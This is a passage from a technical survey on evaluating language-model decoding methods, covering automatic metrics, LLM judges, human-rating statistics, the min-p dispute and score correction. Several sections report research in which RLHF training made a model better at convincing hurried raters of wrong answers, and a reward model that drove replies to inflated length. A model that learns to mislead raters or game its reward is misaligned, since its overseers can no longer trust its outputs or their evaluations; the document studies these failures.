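MINTADJUST beats COMET by 0.0001 across all systems and by 0.007 among the strong ones. The paper presents this as an improvement, and MINTADJUST was more consistent across language pairs, but on average the correction changed very little. Perhaps more importantly, neither of the other neural metrics beat COMET, even though COMET had steered the system in question, so the usual precaution of replacing it with one outside metric would not have helped.

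The choice of inputs mattered more than the correction. MINTADJUST's accuracy rose to 0.851 when the researchers used only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, and to 0.866 when they also trained it on translations from all the other systems. A simple average of the same metrics, scaled segment by segment, reached 0.846 without training. The researchers found these settings by comparing results on the same human ratings, so the best figure is probably somewhat too high.

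### Reranking with an LLM judge

For WMT26, Wu and colleagues responded to weak metrics by replacing the usual one with an LLM judge that compares translations in pairs. Their system prompts a language model for a translation, then prompts it seven more times to improve its latest version. The judge compares every pair of the eight versions in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons. Each version gains a point for a win and loses one for a defeat, and the system selects the version with the highest total.

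On the human-rated WMT25 translations, this ordering matched people's scores much better than any conventional metric did. For English–Chinese, Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5% for the best conventional metric. For English–Russian, it was 31% and 9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash also showed less position bias than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. For English–Chinese, swapping the order of the two translations changed 13.5% of its verdicts, compared with 51% for the older model.

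That is good evidence for a better steering model, but Wu and colleagues don't report human ratings of the system's final translations. The eight candidates in each test came from different translation systems, up to 18 in all. In the competition, the judge chose among successive revisions by one model, which are probably more alike and harder to rank. Gemini 3.5 Flash also wrote half the candidates and made the final choice between its own best translation and GPT-5.4's.

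Another team that scored these translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash would have the same problem as a team that uses COMET both to steer and to score.

### From translation to dialogue

Eisenstein and colleagues also found inflated scores in summaries and conversations. Human raters saw no general gain in Gemini's translations, but that result may not carry over to other tasks. The source text tightly limits what a good translation can say, so a strong model's samples may differ little in quality. Replies to an open question can differ in content, length and tone, which gives a steering model more real variation to use. By the earlier formula, wider variation in quality makes a larger share of the gain real, provided the steering model's errors don't also grow. They might, since a reward model has no source sentence or reference to compare a reply with.

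MBR decoding also suits translation better than it suits open-ended questions. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another, so the candidate most similar to the rest is often a sensible choice. Good answers to a question like "What should I cook tonight?" may have nothing in common, and the most typical answer may be the dullest.

The human evidence also differs between translation and dialogue. MQM measures errors that a translator can point to, such as a missing "not yet" in a sentence about whether an order has shipped. With a chatbot's reply, two people can disagree even if neither has missed anything. If a dialogue study found no gain in human preference, researchers would therefore need to consider whether the raters wanted different things. That is a much smaller concern for translation errors like the missing "not yet".

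## Are human ratings reliable enough to rank decoding methods?

Researchers use human ratings to check reward models and LLM judges, but a human study can also rank two decoding methods wrongly. Many such studies are small, the methods often differ only slightly, and researchers can choose which results to emphasise. The most serious objection is that raters may favour the same long, confident replies that a reward model overrates. Hiring more raters would then make the result more precise without correcting the bias.

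Defenders of human ratings can answer much of the objection, but not all of it, by replying that sampling error has a known size, that other researchers can recheck published scores, and that raters with enough time and expertise find many more faults.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose raters compare two decoding methods once on each of 300 prompts, with no ties. If the methods are evenly matched, the win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/300), or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about ±5.7 points, so a 55% win rate is consistent with an even match.

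A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. To have 80% power to tell a true win rate p from 50%, using the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

These figures exclude ties. If raters call 30% of comparisons ties, researchers need about 1,100 comparisons to get 780 decided ones.

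With only 300 comparisons, a study has a 41% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Small studies that do reach significance also tend to exaggerate a decoding method's lead. In this example, only an observed win rate above 55.7% counts as significant, so every study that detects the lead will overstate it, and their average reported win rate would be about 58%.

### Several ratings of one prompt

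Ratings of the same prompt can overlap in the evidence they provide. If a reply never answers the question, all five people who rate it will probably notice, and the fifth rating adds little to the first. Kohli's correction for panels of LLM judges applies here too. With 60 prompts, five raters each and a correlation of 0.4 between ratings of the same prompt, the 300 ratings are equivalent to 300/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 115, independent ratings, and the margin grows from ±5.7 to ±9.1 points. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't bring it below ±8 points with only 60 prompts. A simple precaution is to average the ratings for each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. The same problem arises when one person rates many prompts, since a preference for long replies can affect all of that person's ratings.

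The choice of prompts can also change the ranking. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed human ratings of 137 systems across 16 datasets. They drew five random subsets of each dataset, and in 87.5% of the datasets the subsets ranked the systems differently. This figure counts even a swap between two nearly equal systems, so it doesn't show that most rankings are unreliable. They also found 270 recent papers in which people rated only a subset of the data, and 39.3% of those papers didn't explain how the subset was chosen. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a team drew several subsets and kept the one that favored its own method.

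### The min-p dispute

A Stanford PhD student spent three months trying to improve on a decoding method called min-p. He came to feel that all such methods were roughly equal, and that he could make any of them win by choosing which results to present. Schaeffer (2025) describes this and the investigation that followed in a blog post, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, then draws one at random. In the rice example, a fraction of 0.2 gives a cut-off of 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, which removes only "off". If "first" had a probability of 0.95, the cut-off would be 0.19 and only "first" would remain. Alignment-Aware Decoding uses the same kind of cut-off. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p mainly for creative writing at high temperatures, where other methods keep too many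 unlikely tokens. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

The human evaluation in the original min-p paper used ratings from 54 people who passed attention checks, out of 70 recruited online. Llama 3 70B wrote three short stories for each condition, always from the prompt "Write me a creative story?" Participants scored each set of three from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The conditions combined three temperatures with a low-diversity setting (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2) and a high-diversity setting (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05). The paper claimed that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p across all settings, and that a statistical test confirmed the difference.

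#### The missing scores and the pooled test

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) examined the published data and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for standard sampling, which removes no tokens. Nguyen and colleagues later restored them. The table gives average quality, then average diversity.

| Setting and temperature | Standard | Top-p | Min-p |
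|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity, 1 | 7.55 / 7.08 | 5.96 / 2.40 | 7.06 / 5.83 |
| Low diversity, 2 | 7.76 / 7.66 | 5.43 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 6.91 |
| Low diversity, 3 | 6.75 / 7.04 | 5.75 / 2.25 | 7.74 / 7.60 |
| High diversity, 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| High diversity, 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| High diversity, 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

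The original test pooled the scores from every setting and compared min-p with top-p once. This can show that min-p did better on average, but not in every setting. Min-p leads top-p by an average of 1.78 points across the table, but by only 0.37 in the high-diversity rows. The low-diversity rows account for 90% of the overall lead. With top-p at 0.1, the model can choose among very few tokens, and participants found the stories much alike. In the restored scores, standard sampling also beats min-p on both measures in two of the six rows.

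Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed only the high-diversity setting because they thought top-p at 0.1 was a poor choice and Nguyen and colleagues had told them that the low-diversity settings were experimental. They ran 12 paired tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods at three temperatures on both measures. Five were significant at the 5% level. Running many tests makes false positives more likely, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Only min-p's lead over standard sampling in quality at temperature 3 remained significant.

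This refutes the claim of consistent superiority, but it doesn't show that the methods are equal. Min-p had the highest average on both measures in all three high-diversity rows, and a study of about 50 people can easily miss a small gain. Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that min-p did not outperform the other methods is justified only if it means that the study didn't demonstrate a gain.

Neither side's tests account for how much the results depend on the choice of stories. Every participant read the same three stories in each condition, so the tests can show that people preferred those stories, but not that they would prefer new ones generated with min-p. The restored scores suggest how much this matters. Standard sampling has no cut-off to adjust, so at temperature 1 its low-diversity and high-diversity conditions should be the same method. Yet it scored 0.41 higher for quality and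 0.58 higher for diversity in one condition than in the other. In the high-diversity condition at that temperature, min-p led standard sampling by only 0.06 for quality and 0.08 for diversity.

#### The second study and the reply

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study. They had found that the first study's software applied temperature after removing tokens instead of before, which weakened the effect of both top-p and min-p. They also replaced the three short texts with one full story, allowed 45 minutes instead of 30, used more common settings for top-p, and told participants to penalise incoherence. The table shows the quality scores.

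| Temperature | Cut-offs | Standard | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top-p 0.9, min-p 0.1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 1 | top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | top-p 0.9, min-p 0.1 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 2 | top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | top-p 0.9, min-p 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |
| 3 | top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues say this study reinforced their findings because min-p stayed fairly coherent at temperatures where the other methods failed. They concede that min-p may score lower at those temperatures than is achievable at lower ones. They also defend comparing methods at the same temperature, arguing that users often choose the temperature themselves. Schaeffer says they posted a public comment acknowledging some of their changes, which he considers incomplete and misleading.

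The data support the narrower claim. A lead of 6.03 to 1.37 is far too large to be rater noise, so anyone set on a high temperature has good reason to use min-p. But someone choosing a decoding method can usually choose the temperature too. At their best settings, the three methods scored 7.43, 7.37 and 7.57 for quality, and these differences are smaller than the standard errors of the individual scores.

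The diversity result depends partly on a disputed number. The revised paper gives min-p a score of 7.80 at temperature 2 with a cut-off of 0.05, which would be the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data. If 5.80 is correct, min-p's best diversity score is 7.10 and top-p's is 6.97, again too close to distinguish the two methods.

#### Unequal tuning

Researchers can also favor a method by trying more settings for it. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare creative writing from each method with writing from standard sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Nguyen's team had tuned min-p about twice as much as top-p for this test, and about ten times as much as standard sampling.

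Each setting had about 700 comparisons, so its win rate had a standard error of about 1.9 points. If a team tries ten settings that are all as good as the baseline, the best will win about 53% of its comparisons on average, just by luck. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of its comparisons, the highest win rate of any method. A second run of that setting with a different random seed won 52.9%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same number of settings for each method on school mathematics problems and found that the best scores were mostly indistinguishable. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two of 12 models. These problems have correct answers, so the result doesn't show which method produces better stories.

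### What misleads raters

To explain why their first study found such small differences, Nguyen and colleagues quote a story that participants rated 7 or 8 out of 10, even though it contained phrases such as "water cascader down massive cavern". One story is weak evidence, and when they told the next group to penalise incoherence, they also told them to value coherence, which min-p was designed to preserve. But controlled experiments have shown that raters can overlook serious faults.

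Length can bias human raters as well as LLM judges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A human study therefore can't rule out length bias unless the researchers control for length.

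Raters can care more about fluent writing than factual accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers and experts compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive versions of their answers. Crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive versions.

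Raters are most easily misled when they can't check a claim in the time available. In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing them, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programming problems. The model had learned to produce answers that looked right because those earned a high reward, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

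That experiment changed the model's weights, but a search during decoding can have a similar effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, tested ways to make chatbots more persuasive on political issues. One was a form of best-of-n, in which a reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. In general, the techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These researchers were optimizing for persuasion, whereas a reward model trained on ordinary preferences would favor persuasive text only to the extent that its raters did. Raters persuaded by a less accurate text would still be reporting a real preference for it.

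### Slower and better-qualified raters

Raters with more time and expertise can find differences that quick ratings miss. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues published new ratings of English-to-Russian translations from the WMT24 competition, comparing seven of the top systems and a human translation on about 500 passages. The original raters used WMT's standard protocol, error span annotation (ESA), and their 0-to-100 scores on these passages put seven of the eight entries in one statistical group.

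In the new protocol, RATE, raters sort errors into 11 categories, grade each one's severity from 1 to 5 instead of as minor or major, and then score accuracy and fluency separately. Thirteen professional translators used it. To test whether the protocol or the raters made the difference, Popov and colleagues also had their in-house evaluators use ESA. These evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need translation experience.

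| Ratings | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage | Groups by 0–100 score | Groups by error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| In-house ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 | 5 |
| RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 | 8 |

RATE separated all eight entries by error penalty. But the in-house evaluators also found six groups by score with the older ESA protocol, so who the raters were and how long they spent probably mattered more than RATE's new categories. The professional translators who used RATE earned twice as much per hour as the in-house evaluators and took about two and a half times as long, so each RATE passage cost roughly five times as much as an in-house ESA one. A team on a fixed budget might do better to collect careful ESA ratings on more passages.

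Raters with a consistent bias can also separate systems clearly, so finding more groups doesn't prove that the ranking is right. Each protocol had different raters, and usually only one person rated each passage. But the extra errors seem to be mostly real. The RATE translators marked 90% of the errors that the original raters had found, while the original raters had marked only 21% of the errors that the RATE translators found.

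The separate scores also show why a single ranking can mislead. The human translation came first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind the systems Dubformer and Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for fluency. Someone translating a contract could reasonably weigh accuracy and fluency differently from someone translating a novel, and so rank the translations differently.

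### When preference and quality differ

A larger sample doesn't make up for raters who can't check what they read. Suppose people prefer a steered method's replies 56% of the time on style, but one in ten of those replies contains a confident false claim, while the baseline's replies contain none. Raters who can't spot the false claims give the steered method a win rate of 56%. Raters who check the claims and reject those replies give it 0.9 × 56%, or about 50%. Collecting 10,000 ratings from the first group would narrow the margin of error to ±1 point, but the estimate would still be about 6 points too high. A team would learn more from 780 comparisons by people with time, relevant knowledge and access to sources.

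A team can also remedy other faults by using more prompts instead of more ratings per prompt, generating several texts for each prompt, and deciding on the main test before seeing any scores. It can try the same number of settings for every method, choose among them on separate prompts, and publish the scores for every method that people rated.

Even well-informed raters may prefer a text that is worse in some respects. In the example above, the 50% win rate looks like a tie, although one method makes false claims in a tenth of its replies and the other makes none. The evaluation needs a separate measure of accuracy to show that difference. Someone might also prefer a cheerful reply about freezing rice that never mentions cooling it quickly. A preference study should record that choice, but someone who knows about food poisoning should judge whether the advice is safe.

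## Does the answer differ between summarisation, dialogue and open-ended writing?

The answer differs between the three tasks, mainly because they differ in how much a rater or scoring model can check. A summary can be checked against its source, but a story only against its prompt. A dialogue reply can be checked against the user's request, though checking its facts may take outside research.

The errors that are hard to detect therefore differ by task. Suppose an article reports that a council voted five to four to close a library. A rater with the article or a fact-checking model can detect that "The council voted unanimously" is wrong. But "The council discussed the library" contains no false claim, so the fact-checking model will pass it even though it omits the decision to close the library. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect when a reward for factual consistency produced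 summaries with fewer numbers. In dialogue, omissions are easier to notice because the user still lacks an answer, but a confident false answer can look as good as a true one. With stories, a reader who sees only one text per method can't tell if a method produces the same plot every time. A hurried reader may also miss nonsense, as some did in the first min-p study.

### Summaries and their sources

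Checking a summary against its source is a narrow task, and a specialised metric can do it well. Gehrmann tested this on SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Using the annotators' instructions, LLMs judged whether the article supported each of 7,793 summaries. Their answers had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human answers, even though the LLMs included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.59 for a fine-tuned version of mT5, an older and much smaller Google model.

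The fine-tuned model was trained on the same collection of ratings, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as how to judge text. The LLMs matched the human answers 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed. The result is a good reason to train a metric if a team already has thousands of ratings for its task, but it is weaker evidence that LLMs are bad at judging text.

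Gehrmann found a similar but less consistent advantage in translation. On a set of difficult pairs, the 550-million-parameter metric CometKiwi picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, CometKiwi was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

#### Selecting sentences instead of whole summaries

A fact-checking model can also help choose the text. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, used a variant of best-of-n that chooses sentences instead of whole summaries. A base model writes 12 summaries of an article, and the method pools their sentences. It scores each sentence for relevance and uses a fact-checking model called MiniCheck to score how well the article supports it. It then picks a fixed number of high-scoring sentences that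 don't repeat one another and arranges them in the order of the source.

Twenty undergraduates compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones for 100 news articles, without knowing which was which. They preferred the selected summary for 61 articles and the ordinary one for 26, called 10 pairs equal and were unsure about 3. They favoured the selected summary in 70% of the 87 pairs where they had a preference, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

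The table compares this result with the automatic scores. BERTScore, like ROUGE, measures similarity to a human-written reference summary, and the next four metrics measure how well the article supports the summary. Each automatic figure is the change in points from ordinary to selected summaries, over 11,490 articles.

| Measure | BART as base model | Llama 3 8B as base model |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −4.9 | −12.6 |
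| BERTScore | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| MiniCheck (also steered the selection) | +2.8 | +11.6 |
| AlignScore | +3.1 | +4.5 |
| FactCC | +4.0 | +4.8 |
| FaithLens | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Raters preferring selected / ordinary (50 pairs) | 32 / 12 | 29 / 14 |

Anyone relying on ROUGE or BERTScore would have rejected a method that people preferred. The raters could see the reference summary and still preferred the text that was less like it. Most of the fact-checking metrics correctly showed an improvement, but MiniCheck, the metric used for steering, was a poor guide to its size. MiniCheck's gain was four times as large for Llama as for BART, while the raters' preference was no stronger. For Llama, MiniCheck also rose more than twice as much as any metric not used for steering. The metrics have different scales, so this doesn't prove that the selection inflated MiniCheck's score, but it fits the pattern in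 translation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may partly reflect similarity between the metrics used for selection and those used for scoring.

The raters also graded the summaries from 1 to 5. The selected summaries scored 0.43 points higher on consistency with the article and 0.63 to 0.89 points higher on relevance, clarity and conciseness. They scored 0.06 points lower on coherence, perhaps because their sentences came from different drafts. A metric that checks one sentence at a time would not detect an awkward transition between two sentences.

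Only one student judged each pair, so we can't tell how often raters would agree. Length may also have helped the selected summaries. With a limit of four sentences, the selected BART summaries averaged 80 words and the ordinary ones 62, although the raters found the selected summaries more concise.

### When a longer answer wins with the judge

Free-form answers have no source that limits what they should contain, so a reward model has more room to favor longer ones. The clearest recent example is a training study, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different reward. One reward came from GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on preference comparisons, and another from PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that predicts a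 human rating by comparing a reply with a reference answer. The other two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers then graded replies to 150 of the prompts on the same criteria, without seeing the models' names.

| Model | Words per reply | GPT-4's grade | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained with GRM | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
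| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Trained with ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Trained with BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| Original 72B model | 220 | 4.13 | 3.61 |

GPT-4 rated the GRM-trained model about as highly as the PrefBERT-trained one, but people graded it well below the original. The disagreement was widest on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain like I'm five", where GPT-4 gave 92% of the GRM-trained model's replies a grade of 4 or 5, while people gave only 15% of them those grades.

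During training, GRM's reward rose with the length of the replies until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The human raters found the replies wordy but also incomplete, possibly because the limit cut some off.

The criteria given to GPT-4 included conciseness, so telling a judge to value short answers may not be enough. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) relies on a similar instruction in its dialogue tests, telling GPT-4 not to let response length influence the evaluation. A safer precaution is to report the average length for each method and check whether the result holds among replies of similar length.

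Some of the human figures in the PrefBERT study are hard to reconcile. The raters also ranked the replies, and the GRM-trained model ranked slightly above the original, with an estimated win rate of 14.8% against 12.6% in a field of seven. The overall human grade for the PrefBERT-trained model, 3.36, is lower than its grade on any of the three sets of prompts, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The raters were also the researchers who had built PrefBERT, and they could probably recognise a 710-word reply even with the model's name hidden. The gap in grades is large enough that the finding probably holds despite these problems, but other raters should repeat the test.

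#### Dialogue, where people and judges can agree

In another training study, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), people and an LLM judge gave a trained model similar win rates. Two of the researchers compared the model's replies with reference replies on 200 examples from HH-RLHF. The model won 70.0% of comparisons according to one researcher, 71.5% according to the other and 68.5% according to GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano disagreed with each researcher on about a quarter of the pairs, but these disagreements mostly cancelled out in the totals. The examples also came from every stage of training, so a single average can't show whether the judge and the raters diverged late in training, when over-optimisation is most likely.

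No decoding study since 2025 seems to have collected both human ratings and reward scores on multi-turn conversations. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* comes closest, with both for single replies to chatbot instructions. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* is more typical. It reports average reward and a measure of repeated phrases on HH-RLHF, and its reward models come from the same families as its base models, Qwen and Llama.

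Training studies are only a rough guide to the effects of decoding methods. Best-of-n can't return a reply longer than the longest one sampled from the base model, so it is unlikely to raise the typical length from 194 words to 710. Token-level steering doesn't have this limit, because it can keep delaying the end of the reply.

### Continuing a text with no right answer

Open-ended writing has no set standard to judge it by, so researchers often use either its resemblance to human writing or a formula for good text. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on two decoding methods in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*.

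The first method is contrastive search. It takes the k most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity

where similarity is the token's closest match to any earlier token, measured on the model's internal representations. Suppose α is 0.6, "again" has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9, and "later" has 0.2 and 0.4. Their scores are −0.34 and −0.16, so "later" wins although it is less probable. The rival method, DoubleExp, changes k and α at every step according to how uncertain the model is, and tends to push α towards 0 or 1.

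MAUVE measures how closely a set of machine texts resembles a set of human texts by converting both into numerical representations and comparing their distributions. It gives one score to the whole collection, so it can miss faults in individual texts. For example, if researchers computed it on continuations without their prompts, shuffling the continuations among the prompts would not change the score, even though almost every continuation would then be off topic.

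QText is the harmonic mean of diversity and coherence. Diversity is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. Coherence measures how probable the continuation is, given its prompt, according to a separate language model. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a method can't make up for incoherence by avoiding repetition. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18.

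The human ratings come from *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues, 2024), in which five native English speakers compared continuations written by GPT-2 XL. Each table cell gives the number for contrastive search first and the number for DoubleExp last. The middle number in the final column is the share of ties.

| Text type | MAUVE | QText | Raters' choice on coherence |
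|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84.1 / 90.7 | 92.0 / 82.8 | 56% / 34% / 10% |
| Wikipedia | 78.0 / 84.1 | 87.6 / 81.5 | 34% / 46% / 20% |
| Fiction | 84.7 / 85.7 | 88.7 / 82.1 | 49% / 31% / 20% |

DoubleExp scores higher on MAUVE for all three types of text, while contrastive search scores higher on QText and the raters preferred it. They also preferred it for fluency, though they called 62% of those comparisons ties. For coherence overall, they chose contrastive search in 48% of comparisons and DoubleExp in 16%. Rodemann and colleagues split the ties evenly between the methods, which changes these figures to 66% and 34% and obscures how often the raters saw no difference.

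The contrast with MAUVE is also a little smaller than it looks, because the MAUVE scores for contrastive search are for k = 5, while the raters read text generated with k = 10. With k = 10, DoubleExp's MAUVE lead on news falls from 6.5 points to 3.1, though it still leads on all three types of text. Garces Arias and colleagues included DoubleExp specifically to show that MAUVE and people can disagree, so the example is little evidence of how often they do.

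*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) found that contrastive search scored lower on MAUVE than most other methods even though people preferred it, and that coherence and diversity together matched the human judgments better than MAUVE did.

QText may have succeeded because its scoring formula closely resembles the rule that chose the text, which should worry an evaluator. Contrastive search rewards probable tokens and penalises those similar to earlier tokens, while QText rewards probable text and penalises repetition. In this case, the human ratings show that the agreement was not merely circular.

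#### A newer base model

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and its faults may not resemble those of current models. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to continue 50 news and Wikipedia passages with five decoding methods. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.61 with Q*Text, a later formula that also includes perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is). The correlation with diversity alone was 0.51, so much of what the raters disliked may have been repetition. A score that mainly detects repetition will be less useful for comparing methods that rarely produce it.

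MAUVE's ranking again differed from the human raters'. Of the five methods, it placed top-p sampling last and beam search second, whereas the raters placed top-p first, with an average score of 2.69, and beam search last, with 2.00. Each MAUVE score used only 50 texts, too few for a dependable ranking. The correlation between the two raters' scores was only 0.53, so a study of open-ended text needs more than two raters to separate methods of similar quality.

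Readers should also check which QText formula a paper uses. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) includes MAUVE as a third component, so if MAUVE underrates a method, that would lower the method's score under this formula but not under the one in the table.

These tests mostly measure how well a model continues factual prose. For stories, people may care more about surprise or voice, which repetition counts and predictability scores can't measure. A highly predictable story would score well on coherence but might bore readers.

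The table below sets out the differences by task. An asterisk marks an entry that rests on a single study.

| Task | What people weigh | What automatic scores overrate | Most informative check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Coverage of the main points; clarity and conciseness* | Length; vague claims that are hard to get wrong* | Raters who have the source, plus a fact-checking metric that played no part in decoding |
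| Dialogue and free-form answers | Whether the reply answers the request at a suitable length* | Length; replies written as lists* | Blind human comparisons of replies of similar length, with a separate check of factual claims |
| Open-ended writing | Staying on topic*; lack of repetition* | Resemblance to human text across a whole collection | Several readers per text, with time to read it in full and several texts per prompt |

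## Can automatic scores be corrected with a small number of human ratings?

A few hundred human ratings can correct a judge model's win rate if people rate a random sample of the decoding method's own texts. The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it usually saves only a modest number of ratings compared with using human ratings alone, because judges often disagree with people on individual pairs.

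The standard technique is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. An automatic judge compares a large number of pairs, and both the judge and people compare a smaller random set. The method then uses the difference between the human and judge results on the smaller set to correct the judge's result on the larger one. Unlike MINTADJUST, which learns only from other metrics, this method can correct an error that all the automatic scorers share.

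### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares a steered decoding method with ordinary sampling and prefers the steered text in 62% of 5,000 pairs. On another 400 random pairs from the same two methods, the judge prefers the steered text in 63% and people prefer it in 55%, with no ties. The judge overrates the steered method by 8 points on the rated pairs, so the corrected win rate is

62 + (55 − 63) = 54%

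This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but it may not be precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance as

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

where N is the number of pairs that only the judge compared and n is the number that people also rated. Count a win for the steered method as 1 and a loss as 0. The first term is 0.62 × 0.38/5,000 = 0.00005.

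For the second term, suppose people and the judge disagree on a quarter of pairs. The human result minus the judge's is then 1 or −1 on those pairs and 0 on the rest, with an average of −0.08. Its variance is 0.25 − 0.08² = 0.244, and dividing by 400 gives 0.00061. The total is 0.00066, so the standard error, its square root, is 2.6 percentage points.

The 400 human ratings alone give 55%, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or 2.5 points. Adding the 5,000 automatic comparisons therefore makes the estimate slightly less precise, because the judge's disagreements with people add more noise than the extra comparisons remove. If the judge and people disagreed on only 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 1.7 points.

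The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The weighted estimate is

55 + λ × (62 − 63)

With λ = 1 this is the 54% above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The judge's bias raises both the 62 and the 63, so it cancels. What remains is evidence about whether the 400 rated pairs happened to favor the steered method. The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

The judge's win rate for the steered text is 8 points higher than people's, and the two disagree on 25% of pairs, so the judge alone prefers the steered text on 16.5% of pairs and people alone prefer it on 8.5%. Both prefer it on 55 − 8.5 = 46.5%. The covariance is 0.465 − 0.55 × 0.63 = 0.1185, and the judge's variance on the rated pairs is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233. That gives λ = 0.1185/(1.08 × 0.233) = 0.47 and an estimate of 54.5%.

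This weight lowers the variance by 0.1185²/(1.08 × 400 × 0.233) = 0.00014, from 0.00062 with the human ratings alone to 0.00048. The standard error falls to 2.2 points, which would take about 516 human ratings without the judge. Running the judge on a million more pairs would still leave the standard error at about 2.2 points. To reduce it much further, the team needs more human ratings or a judge that agrees with people more often.

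### How many ratings the correction saves

With unlimited automatic comparisons, the share of human ratings saved equals the squared correlation between the human and automatic preferences. In the example the correlation is 0.49, so the saving is at most 24%. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) measured the saving in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, using human votes from Chatbot Arena and the smaller MT-Bench. The table shows the average saving over pairs of language models with at least 100 votes.

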